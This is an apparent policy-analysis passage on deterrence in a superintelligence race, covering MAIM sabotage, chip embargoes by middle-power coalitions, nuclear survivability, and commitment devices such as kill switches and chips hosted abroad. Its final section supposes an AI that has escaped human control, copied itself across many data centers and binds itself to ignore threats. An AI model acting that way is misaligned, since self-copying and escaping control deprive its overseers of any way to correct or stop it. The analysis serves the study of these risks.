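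But the threat may do little to discourage the leader. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that stops its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it has little to lose by trying. If a decisive advantage is worth 100 to the leader and the project costs 5, the leader will go ahead whenever it sees more than a 5 percent chance of finishing. To deter it, its rivals have to convince it that they are at least 95 percent likely to stop the project. Gallois could argue that a 5 percent chance of French retaliation was enough because the damage would be far greater than the prize. Under MAIM, the punishment is small compared with an enormous prize, so the threat needs a very high chance of success.

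Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed at a recursion might push that state toward safer methods, and protecting the project would take money and time away from research. This is reasonable, but it supports slowing the leader down, a more modest aim than deterring it. Fear of a wider war would add to the leader's expected loss, though the trailing state would share it.

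The timing also brings MAIM close to preventive war. A trailing state can't count on retaliating later, because its nuclear forces might not survive a rival's large AI lead. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, and in September 2025 they compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its attackers were much stronger. The United States was also the stronger side when it considered striking China in 1963 and North Korea in 1994, as was the Soviet Union when it threatened China in 1969. If the United States leads in AI, MAIM requires China to attack a stronger country that has thousands of nuclear weapons.

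### Where the red line would be

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney check whether MAIM has seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, other states can see it coming, and they know who launched it. The victim's weapons would survive, and its retaliation would succeed. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand this whole arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that MAIM lacks a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and that it may lack the other three features.

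Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these features matter only for retaliation. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody finds out who was responsible, so MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. But they also say that early, limited sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival knows who did it and why. A company whose training run fails may suspect a software bug, and a government that can't identify the attacker doesn't know whom to negotiate with.

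Without a clear line, the United States could use salami tactics, adding computing power and automating a little more of its research at a time without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say a recursion is a usable line, because a state could tell when a huge number of AI systems were designing their successors without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if it proved faster.

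They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. France was similarly vague about its vital interests, and added a final warning in case an enemy misjudged them. The absence of an attack on the grid is weak evidence, however, because other states may have had no reason to attack it. The American threat also concerns an obvious act of destruction, whereas AI companies train larger models all the time.

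A treaty could specify in advance what AI development is forbidden. MIRI cites a 2023 proposal by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for an international ban on frontier AI development. The states in the agreement would be willing to bomb the data center of a state that broke the ban. That plan also risks war, but every state would know the rule, whereas under MAIM each state can decide for itself when a rival has gone too far.

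### What rivals can see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four obstacles to monitoring a rival's AI progress. Better algorithms may matter as much as chips, computing power and data centers, but they are harder to track. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The agencies also have to watch many laboratories and work sites at once. Finally, spying can cause a crisis, because a government that catches foreign agents in a laboratory can't tell whether they came to monitor its research or steal it.

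In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less computing power than its American competitors used. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The release revealed what DeepSeek had achieved, but if a company kept a similar advance secret, officials might not learn of it until much later.

Governments can also see a threat where there is none. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Suppose a real bid for dominance happens in one year out of fifty, and a government's analysts have a 90 percent chance of noticing it. If they also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years, nearly three-quarters of their alarms will be false, and a government that attacked after every alarm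 would mostly hit harmless projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would help by giving states a reason to accept inspections and other verification. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat would work before inspections exist, when states would already have to rely on it.

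Outsiders may also be unable to verify that an AI project has accelerated. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported faster progress at the American company Anthropic. The assessment was based on internal data, much of which was left out of the published version. A foreign government would have to trust METR's judgment or steal the data.

A leader that doubles its pace can also open a large gap without any single event for a rival to react to. A rival that starts six months behind and keeps to the old pace will be eighteen months behind after a year, measured in progress at the old rate.

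Rivals may not agree on how large the gap is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may honestly disagree about who is ahead.

Foreign intelligence services may know more about AI projects than the public does, since security at many AI companies is poor. But if companies improve their security, as they have good reason to, rival governments will see less than they can now.

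### Projects that are hard to disable

A state that leads in AI and expects sabotage can protect its data centers, put some of them underground or spread its training over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that it can rebuild whatever it loses. Nuclear deterrence is more stable when each side's weapons are hard to destroy, but mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable.

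Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such defenses would take a lot of time and effort and slow the project, and that a state that built them despite demands for openness would reveal its hostile intentions. The first point is sound for now, because so much computing power is in a few enormous buildings. The second is weaker, because a company also needs good security against criminals, and a rival could easily mistake ordinary precautions for preparations to race.

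Some supporters of MAIM might therefore want the leading states to deliberately leave their projects exposed. Delaney suggests that they could build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what they were doing. An American company or government seems unlikely to agree to this while China is trying to steal its models. Theft might reduce the need for sabotage, though, since a rival with a copy of the leader's best model is no longer far behind.

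Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to be temporary at best. Destroying data centers would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips, and eventually a dangerous project may not need a large data center. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years and be much easier to hide. They also worry that defenses against cyberattack and covert sabotage could improve first, which would leave a missile strike as the only threat and remove the cautious early steps that are supposed to make MAIM safe.

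### The danger of war

The leader can also deter the sabotage. In 2018 the American government announced it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American dominance to that of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of warning as proof that vague threats work. If they are right, that counts against MAIM, because an attack on a large AI data center could easily fall under the American warning.

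The RAND commentary calls the threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance deserves this description, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect international norms to change as governments understand what is at stake. But until those norms change, most countries would see a missile strike on a data center as starting a war, and the attacker would have to justify it with intelligence it might not want to reveal.

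Both sides of the debate accept that a race to superintelligence could lead to war even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. They argue that a known sequence of smaller steps would make this less likely, because each step would leave time to negotiate. That depends on the leading state responding to the early steps by slowing down, but it might instead speed up to finish before the attacks got worse.

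Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They note that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think either country might take a similar risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. By then, however, the attacker would have the least time to try milder measures first.

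Mazarr and Mueller, who both worked on the RAND commentary, have also written about ways to reduce the fear of coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the earlier example, the trailing state expected to lose 100 if its rival dominated it, and would accept up to an 8 percent risk of nuclear war to prevent that. If better defenses cut the loss to 30, it would accept only about 2.4 percent. Such defenses would help only if they let a state withstand a rival with superintelligence, which MAIM's supporters doubt.

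### Why a race might have no brake

The economist David Tan argues that the danger of losing control of a superintelligent AI may not by itself make states careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) compares a nuclear standoff with a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can.

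In the nuclear case, a state considers a disarming strike. The prize is worth V, and acting costs I. The strike succeeds with probability π. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and does D in damage. Striking is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, while waiting preserves the peace and is worth 0. The state should strike only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

In the AI case, π is the chance that the AI turns out to be safe, and D is the damage from a catastrophe that hits everyone. S is the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. Deploying first is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. Coming second is worth SπV − (1 − π)D, because the second state suffers the same catastrophe if the leader's AI goes wrong. When Tan sets the two equal, the terms containing D cancel, and a state should deploy first if the prize is worth more than

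I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The table shows how large the prize has to be in each case if I is 1 and the second state gets nothing.

| Chance of success (π) | Damage (D) | Prize that justifies a nuclear strike | Prize that justifies deploying AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 202 | 2 |

Making nuclear war twice as destructive nearly doubles the prize needed to justify a strike, but making an AI catastrophe twice as bad doesn't change the prize needed to justify deploying. With a prize of 50, π at 0.5 and D at 100, the expected loss is 26 for deploying first and 50 for coming second. Each state therefore rushes to deploy, even though both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here from 2 to 102, the "suicide region".

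A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of building safe AI at 50 percent and its rival's at 49, the threshold in this example falls from 2 to 0. Tan notes that the leaders of several AI companies have justified racing on similar grounds.

It is easy to think that the result follows simply from everyone sharing the catastrophe. But the shared damage cancels only because Tan also assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy, with the same chance of disaster. He treats the rival's acceleration as given rather than as something to deter. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r. If the second state gets nothing, the threshold becomes

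(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

With π at 0.5 and D at 100, the threshold is 2 when the rival is certain to deploy, 22 when r is 80 percent, and 52 when r is 50 percent. If the rival would also wait, the threshold is 102, the same as in the nuclear case. Tan mentions a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI would be greater than the benefit of being first.

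The value of r therefore matters a great deal, but nobody knows it. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. American leaders may start the race they fear losing if they wrongly assume that r is 1.

Neither state in Tan's model can sabotage the other, so the model neither supports nor refutes MAIM, but it helps show what MAIM would have to achieve. If a state that waited had an 80 percent chance of disabling its rival's project, r would fall to 20 percent and the threshold would rise from 2 to 82. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage leads to war and the loss of independence from coming second, which Tan describes but does not count separately in the equations. Counting that loss would make both racing and sabotage more attractive.

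Tan's own remedies change the rewards. One makes whoever deploys uncertified AI forfeit a large deposit, and another shares the benefits. With π at 0.5 and D at 100, removing the incentive to deploy too early would require giving the second state about 49.5 percent of the benefits. That state would also have to believe that a far stronger state would keep sharing them.

Inspections alone might only postpone the race. Tan argues that the leader can take the time to be careful as long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from AGI. But once inspectors report that one side is close, the other may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing. Under MAIM, the same report might lead the other side to attack.

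### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not say what these would be. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

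US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

A government could use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious project before acting against it, or to explain that a failed training run was not the result of an attack. The channel would work better if both sides had agreed on what counts as suspicious. The public accounts of the two summits mention no limit on automated AI research and no inspections of data centers. The United States has meanwhile tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, which gives Chinese leaders more reason to think it is trying to win.

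## A coalition of middle powers against an AI leader

The United States and China have mostly discussed the dangers of AI with each other, though other countries could lose just as much. Many of those countries are middle powers, states with economic or military weight that cannot compete with the two superpowers at the AI frontier. Alone, a middle power can do little more than side with one superpower and hope to keep its independence if that superpower wins. But a few middle powers produce things required to make every advanced AI chip, and a few have nuclear weapons. Several groups have proposed ways for middle powers to jointly pressure the capability leader, meaning whichever state, company or AI system is well ahead of all others.

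### Three plans

The most ambitious plan is a draft agreement for middle powers that want to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It would take effect once its members together had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The drafters think a group of that size could put real pressure on a superpower, and they don't want early members to suffer serious harm before the group is large enough to matter.

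The population threshold is harder to meet. The European Union, Britain and Japan produce about a quarter of the world's output but have only about 8 percent of its people. Adding South Korea, Canada and Australia would raise the population share to about 9 percent. Adding India alone would meet the threshold, but adding Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria together would fall slightly short.

Coalition members would stop selling AI chips and software to nonmembers, restrict imports of AI services from them, and accept inspections of their own AI projects. If a nonmember's research crossed an agreed red line, all members would impose the same penalty at the same time. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In the extreme case, members would treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack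 and claim a right of self-defense. The drafters hope that staying outside would become a greater disadvantage as the group grew, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining.

Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for superintelligence, expects the United States to build it and wants middle powers to bargain for a share. The middle powers would supply chips and diplomatic support to help the United States stay ahead of China. In return, their companies and armed forces would get the same access to leading AI models as their American counterparts. If the United States refused, the middle powers would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

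The United States might still break the deal once superintelligence had made it strong enough to manage without allies. Middle powers would therefore demand a kill switch, a means of destroying American data centers if they lost access. Those with nuclear weapons would keep forces that could survive a first strike. The middle powers would also ask the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to help it crush other countries.

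In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose starting with the superpowers instead. The United States and China would join early, halt dangerous AI development at home and enforce the halt elsewhere. MIRI argues that this could work even if some countries stayed out, because those countries could not get enough chips. In *The Coalition* (2025), it adds that some governments and companies want superintelligence too much to be deterred, so members would have to make it impossible for them to build it. MIRI's *Summary* allows, as a last resort, narrow cyber and military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

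MIRI's coalition would be the stronger side if both superpowers joined. MIRI's argument is much less useful to middle powers if the AI leader refuses to join. A coalition without the United States would lack the companies that design most AI chips and much of the intelligence needed to find secret projects.

### What a chip embargo could do

MIRI identifies the steps in chipmaking that depend on only a few companies. Middle powers control several of them.

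| Step | Main companies | Location | Likely effect if middle powers stopped supplying the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Nvidia | United States | None, because the leader controls this step |
| Making the processors | TSMC | Taiwan | Deliveries of most new AI chips stop within months |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Severe shortage, though Micron could still supply some |
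| Making the most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Little at first, but fewer new chip plants some years later |

A cut-off would hurt the leader slowly because it would keep the chips it already had. MIRI expects these chips to wear out and become obsolete but does not estimate how fast. Better algorithms would also let the leader do more with the same chips. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

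Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and would normally double that every year. Under an embargo, it gets no new chips and loses 10 percent of its existing chips each year. The last column uses the lowest estimate that Barnett cites.

| | Hardware without an embargo | Hardware under an embargo | The same, adjusted for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one year | 200 | 90 | 270 |
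| After two years | 400 | 81 | 729 |

After two years the leader would have only a fifth of the hardware it had expected, and it could lose its lead if its rival still had a supply. But it could do seven times as much as when the embargo began, though progress might slow because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. An embargo still looks much more useful against a leader years from superintelligence than one months away.

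The leader could also prepare by stockpiling chips and building chip plants at home. Like a disarming strike, this would weaken the coalition's ability to do damage, but without violence. TSMC's new plants in the United States already reduce the damage that Taiwan could do by cutting off exports.

Broad trade sanctions would work faster. The 2026 war with Iran cost the United States less than half a percent of annual output, but the rise in fuel prices helped persuade President Trump to accept a ceasefire. An embargo by countries with a fifth or more of the world's economy could cost far more.

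The United States, as the AI leader, could retaliate by denying coalition members its AI models, cloud computing and chip designs. The chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML also contain American parts. The United States could also threaten to withdraw military protection, a risk that limited what European governments were willing to do over Greenland. Taiwan could do the most damage in the first year, but it relies on the United States to help defend it against China. The Netherlands is safer, but withholding ASML's machines would take the longest to do damage.

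### A prize worth almost any cost

Forethought suggests that the United States could produce 99 percent of the world's output after developing superintelligence. It now produces about a quarter, so its output would roughly quadruple even if the world economy did not grow. Over ten years, it would gain the equivalent of 30 years of its current output. If an embargo cost it a tenth of its current output for three years, it would lose 0.3 years' worth. Leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, the expected gain from defying the embargo would exceed that loss if the chance of success were above 1 percent.

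American leaders may not expect anything like this. But the middle-power agreement's drafters concede that a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses, so even complete economic isolation might fail. They hope economic pressure would at least slow the superpowers and give members time to strengthen their military threats.

A leader that doesn't want to dominate anyone may still refuse to stop developing AI if it thinks a rival will overtake it. The coalition would impose its penalties on China too, but American export controls already limit China's access to the best chips, and China is trying to build its own supply chain. An embargo might therefore hurt the United States more than China. American leaders could then see giving in as handing China the lead.

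French strategists argued that the Soviet Union could not risk being crippled while it faced the United States. The threat Forethought describes, selling chips to China, would exploit a similar fear in Washington. Losing those chips to China might be the most painful thing middle powers could inflict on the United States without using force. But it would also convince American leaders that they had to hurry, and it would speed up the Chinese program that the middle-power agreement is supposed to stop.

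Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful that self-interest could lead the superpowers to pause. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that hits both. When the states are nearly level and the winner takes everything, both tend to race. If they think the catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. Between these two cases, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too.

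A simplified version shows how bad a state must think the catastrophe would be before it prefers to pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and coming second is worth nothing. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, so pausing is worth 0.5. Suppose a state that races while the other pauses has an 85 percent chance of winning safely and a 15 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. Racing is then the better choice unless the catastrophe is at least 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If coming second is worth 0.3, pausing is worth 0.65 and the catastrophe has to be only 1.3 times as bad.

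Middle powers might therefore do better to make second place more bearable than to increase the penalties for racing. They could press for an agreement to share AI's benefits, or keep nuclear forces that make conquering them too dangerous. They could also try to convince the leading country's citizens that the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

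### Whether nuclear forces would survive

An article in Lawfare argues that the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives the technology's arrival. If deterrence doesn't survive, states will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. The danger of coming second therefore depends largely on whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear state.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to defeat a state's deterrent. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon, disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever was launched.

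Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and ocean noise masks the faint sounds of a modern submarine. Winter-Levy thinks that AI could help combine data from sonar, satellites and underwater drones, but that the submarines' owner could jam the sensors or fool them with recordings of submarines. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at once.

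In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only one, using AI to analyze passive sonar, could improve detection. Sanchez expects that improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

The political scientist James Fearon extends the argument to superintelligence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state can keep its command systems off any outside network. If missile defenses improve, it can smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon also points out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, so the attacker's leaders would have to trust a huge, untested plan to work the first time,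 however good their AI is.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost is the main obstacle to missile defense and that AI could remove it. Engineering, testing and paperwork account for much of the price of satellites and missiles, and Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can counter missile defense by building more missiles. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender can afford more interceptors than the attacker can afford missiles.

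A leader with such low costs could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Satellites could use radar to look for submarines' surface wakes and lasers to look for their hulls. The lasers can reach about 200 meters down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines.

Pimpale's plan relies on satellites to show the drones where to start searching, but Sanchez's findings suggest that satellites would not detect submarines well enough. Sanchez assesses only known technologies, however, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their own conclusions, because the other side might not have time to respond. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, raise the same problem in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began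 in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. The class is supposed to serve until late in the century, but an AI leader might find a way to counter it much sooner.

Tan assumes that a state with safe AGI would dominate in every area and leave its rival no credible second strike. This assumption seems too strong for the first years of a lead. Faster research would not let the leader rehearse the attack, and the leader would still have to build and launch the satellites. Delaney thinks even an ambitious attempt to disable an arsenal with tiny drones would probably leave dozens of warheads intact. The outcome is much less certain over a decade or more, if the leader's industry grows much faster than anyone else's.

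Most of this debate is about Russian and Chinese forces, which are much larger than the European ones. Britain and France can each count on having only one missile submarine at sea. A leader with a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine would have a 90 percent chance of destroying both, but only a 60 percent chance of destroying all of them if there were ten. Britain also depends on the United States to supply and maintain its missiles, so its force is a poor basis for threatening Washington.

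A 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation would still deter an invasion of France for any ordinary gain, but it would not prevent the AI leader from building superintelligence. A French president would hardly start a nuclear war to stop an AI training run, even if an agreement defined the training as an armed attack. The AI leader could also overwhelm other economies without sending soldiers.

The fear of losing a deterrent could be dangerous even before anyone was able to destroy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state could lose confidence in deterrence merely from the impression that a rival can find its weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states might respond by letting machines decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. This would risk an accidental war, as North Korea's 2022 law does.

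### Acting together at a visible line

The middle-power agreement would set its red lines and penalties in advance so that no government had to decide alone whether to act. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues for clear rules. He distinguishes security threats based on well-defined safety standards from a preemptive attack, which becomes tempting partly because no such standards exist. A leader is more likely to comply if it knows exactly what would end the penalties. Clear rules would also fix one of the main weaknesses of MAIM.

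A limit on computing power for training is the easiest red line to monitor. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, most of which are in a few large data centers. Members could let inspectors confirm how they were using their chips, but a leader outside the agreement would not, so the coalition would have to rely on satellite images, records of chip sales and spies. It could probably detect a huge new data center but might not notice that the leader had begun using an existing one to automate AI research.

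When coalition members impose penalties together, it is harder for the leader to punish one of them as an example. But the leader could still offer members separate deals. Free riding, which already weakens European trade retaliation, would be worse in a coalition without a common government. The proposal for the agreement suggests heavy penalties for members that leave, which would hold the group together once it existed but would also make governments more reluctant to join. It relies mainly on members fearing superintelligence so much that no deal from a superpower could tempt them.

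If full economic isolation failed, the only remaining step would be an attack, and very few middle powers could attack data centers in the United States or China. The claimed right of self-defense would make an attack easier to justify but not easier to carry out. The leader could also weaken the coalition's means of pressure one at a time, as Israel did to Hezbollah, so that no single loss seemed to justify a full response.

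Forethought's kill switch would solve the problem of reach by putting the means of destruction inside the leader's data centers. But the United States would have to agree to install it and then leave it alone for years. A country with superintelligence might well find a way to disable it without anyone noticing.

### How a leader could show restraint

If middle powers trusted the leader not to abuse its power, they would have less reason to threaten it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could earn that trust. It mainly concerns rivals that might start a war out of fear, but an ally has the same reason to doubt American promises.

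Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. Penalties that matter to the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change if new leaders took office or if overwhelming power changed the current ones.

In the model, the leader makes a commitment, and then its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, a promise restrains it only if the leader would lose at least 100 by breaking it. Damage to its reputation would rarely be that large. Spending money in advance to show good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive leader could spend 20, wait until it was strong enough to attack safely, and still gain 80.

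The commitment has to carry a penalty that applies only if the leader breaks it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them. Middle powers would be natural hosts, and data centers on their soil would also give them some of the security that Forethought wants from a kill switch. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked someone else. It would also have to keep enough chips abroad for their loss to matter.

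More speculative ideas include weapons with built-in limits that let them fire only in response to an attack, and an automatic system that would cut power to military data centers if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare the automatic system to the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Either side would have an incentive to fool the system's sensors.

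The United States could also instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help attack them, which is close to what Forethought wants. But developers cannot yet make AI models refuse reliably, and outsiders have no good way to check whether anyone has retrained a model or built a secret one. Forethought admits that the promise would be truly binding only if the United States gave up political and military power to an AI that it could never overrule, and no American government seems likely to agree to that.

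Weaker measures could still help, because other governments are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse one. In the earlier example of sabotage, a state that believed it had a 50 percent chance of being dominated would accept up to a 4 percent risk of nuclear war to stop its rival's project. If inspections, chips held abroad and limits on the president's war powers reduced that chance to 10 percent, it would accept a risk of less than 1 percent.

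The leader would also need assurances that, if it stopped its program, the embargo would end, its rivals would stop as well, and the coalition would not use the same threat to demand something else. Patell and Guest recognize that commitments meant to protect sovereignty could invite less reasonable demands. The middle-power agreement addresses some of these concerns by applying the same rules to everyone, and MIRI would reward members with access to shared computing power for safe uses. But Washington would probably most want assurance that China would keep its side of the bargain, and middle powers could not make China do so.

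### How long the pressure would last

Middle powers are losing some of their means of pressure as AI improves. Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI, several of which would directly weaken a coalition, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Development | Can governments reverse it? | Effect on a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of chips spread to places nobody tracks | With difficulty | It can no longer find every large project |
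| Better algorithms reduce the need for chips | Almost certainly not | Chip supply gives it less influence |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost certainly not | Stopping further training is no longer enough |
| Economies come to depend on AI | With difficulty | Restrictions cost its own members more |
| States refuse inspections | Yes | It cannot confirm that anyone has stopped |
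| States lack credible penalties | Yes | Violators have little to fear |

Restraint becomes much harder once a developer has trained a dangerous model. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the developer cannot prove to other governments that it has deleted every copy.

Better algorithms alone could make an embargo ineffective within a few years by reducing the number of chips a project needs to fewer than the leader already has. In the earlier example, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. At the lowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, it would need about 400 in five years, and at the highest, fewer than 30 after two years.

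Nobody knows exactly when restraint will become impossible, and Barnett doubts there will be a clear warning. The recommended response is to preserve the option of restraint now by tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location and keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places. These steps cost little compared with an embargo, but they would not give middle powers more influence if chipmaking became concentrated in the United States.

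A coalition's embargo would work best while the leader still needed new chips and superintelligence was years away, but few governments would accept a serious economic loss over a danger that still seemed remote. By the time they were frightened enough to act, the leader might have the chips it needed and be too close to superintelligence to stop. Forethought also expects middle powers to lose bargaining power the longer they wait. A coalition would probably have to organize and agree on penalties before it had firm evidence that it needed to.

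### If the leader is an AI system

A coalition might also face an AI system that had escaped human control, which Generous and colleagues think "might be impossible to deter or threaten". De Gaulle's argument that a country dies only once might not apply to an AI that had copied itself to many data centers, because it could survive the loss of most of them. It might still need electricity, chips and people to maintain them, so an attack that could not destroy it could still slow it down and reduce its influence. Whether that would deter it depends on its goals, which its opponents might not know. Threats would fail if the AI could commit in advance to ignoring them, like the driver in Chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Rendall and colleagues think AGI might help states make binding commitments, and an AI that could change its own programming might be able to bind itself too. But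 this would help the AI only if the coalition believed the commitment, and people cannot yet reliably verify how an AI will behave. A coalition that did believe it would have no reason to make threats and could only try to disable the AI.
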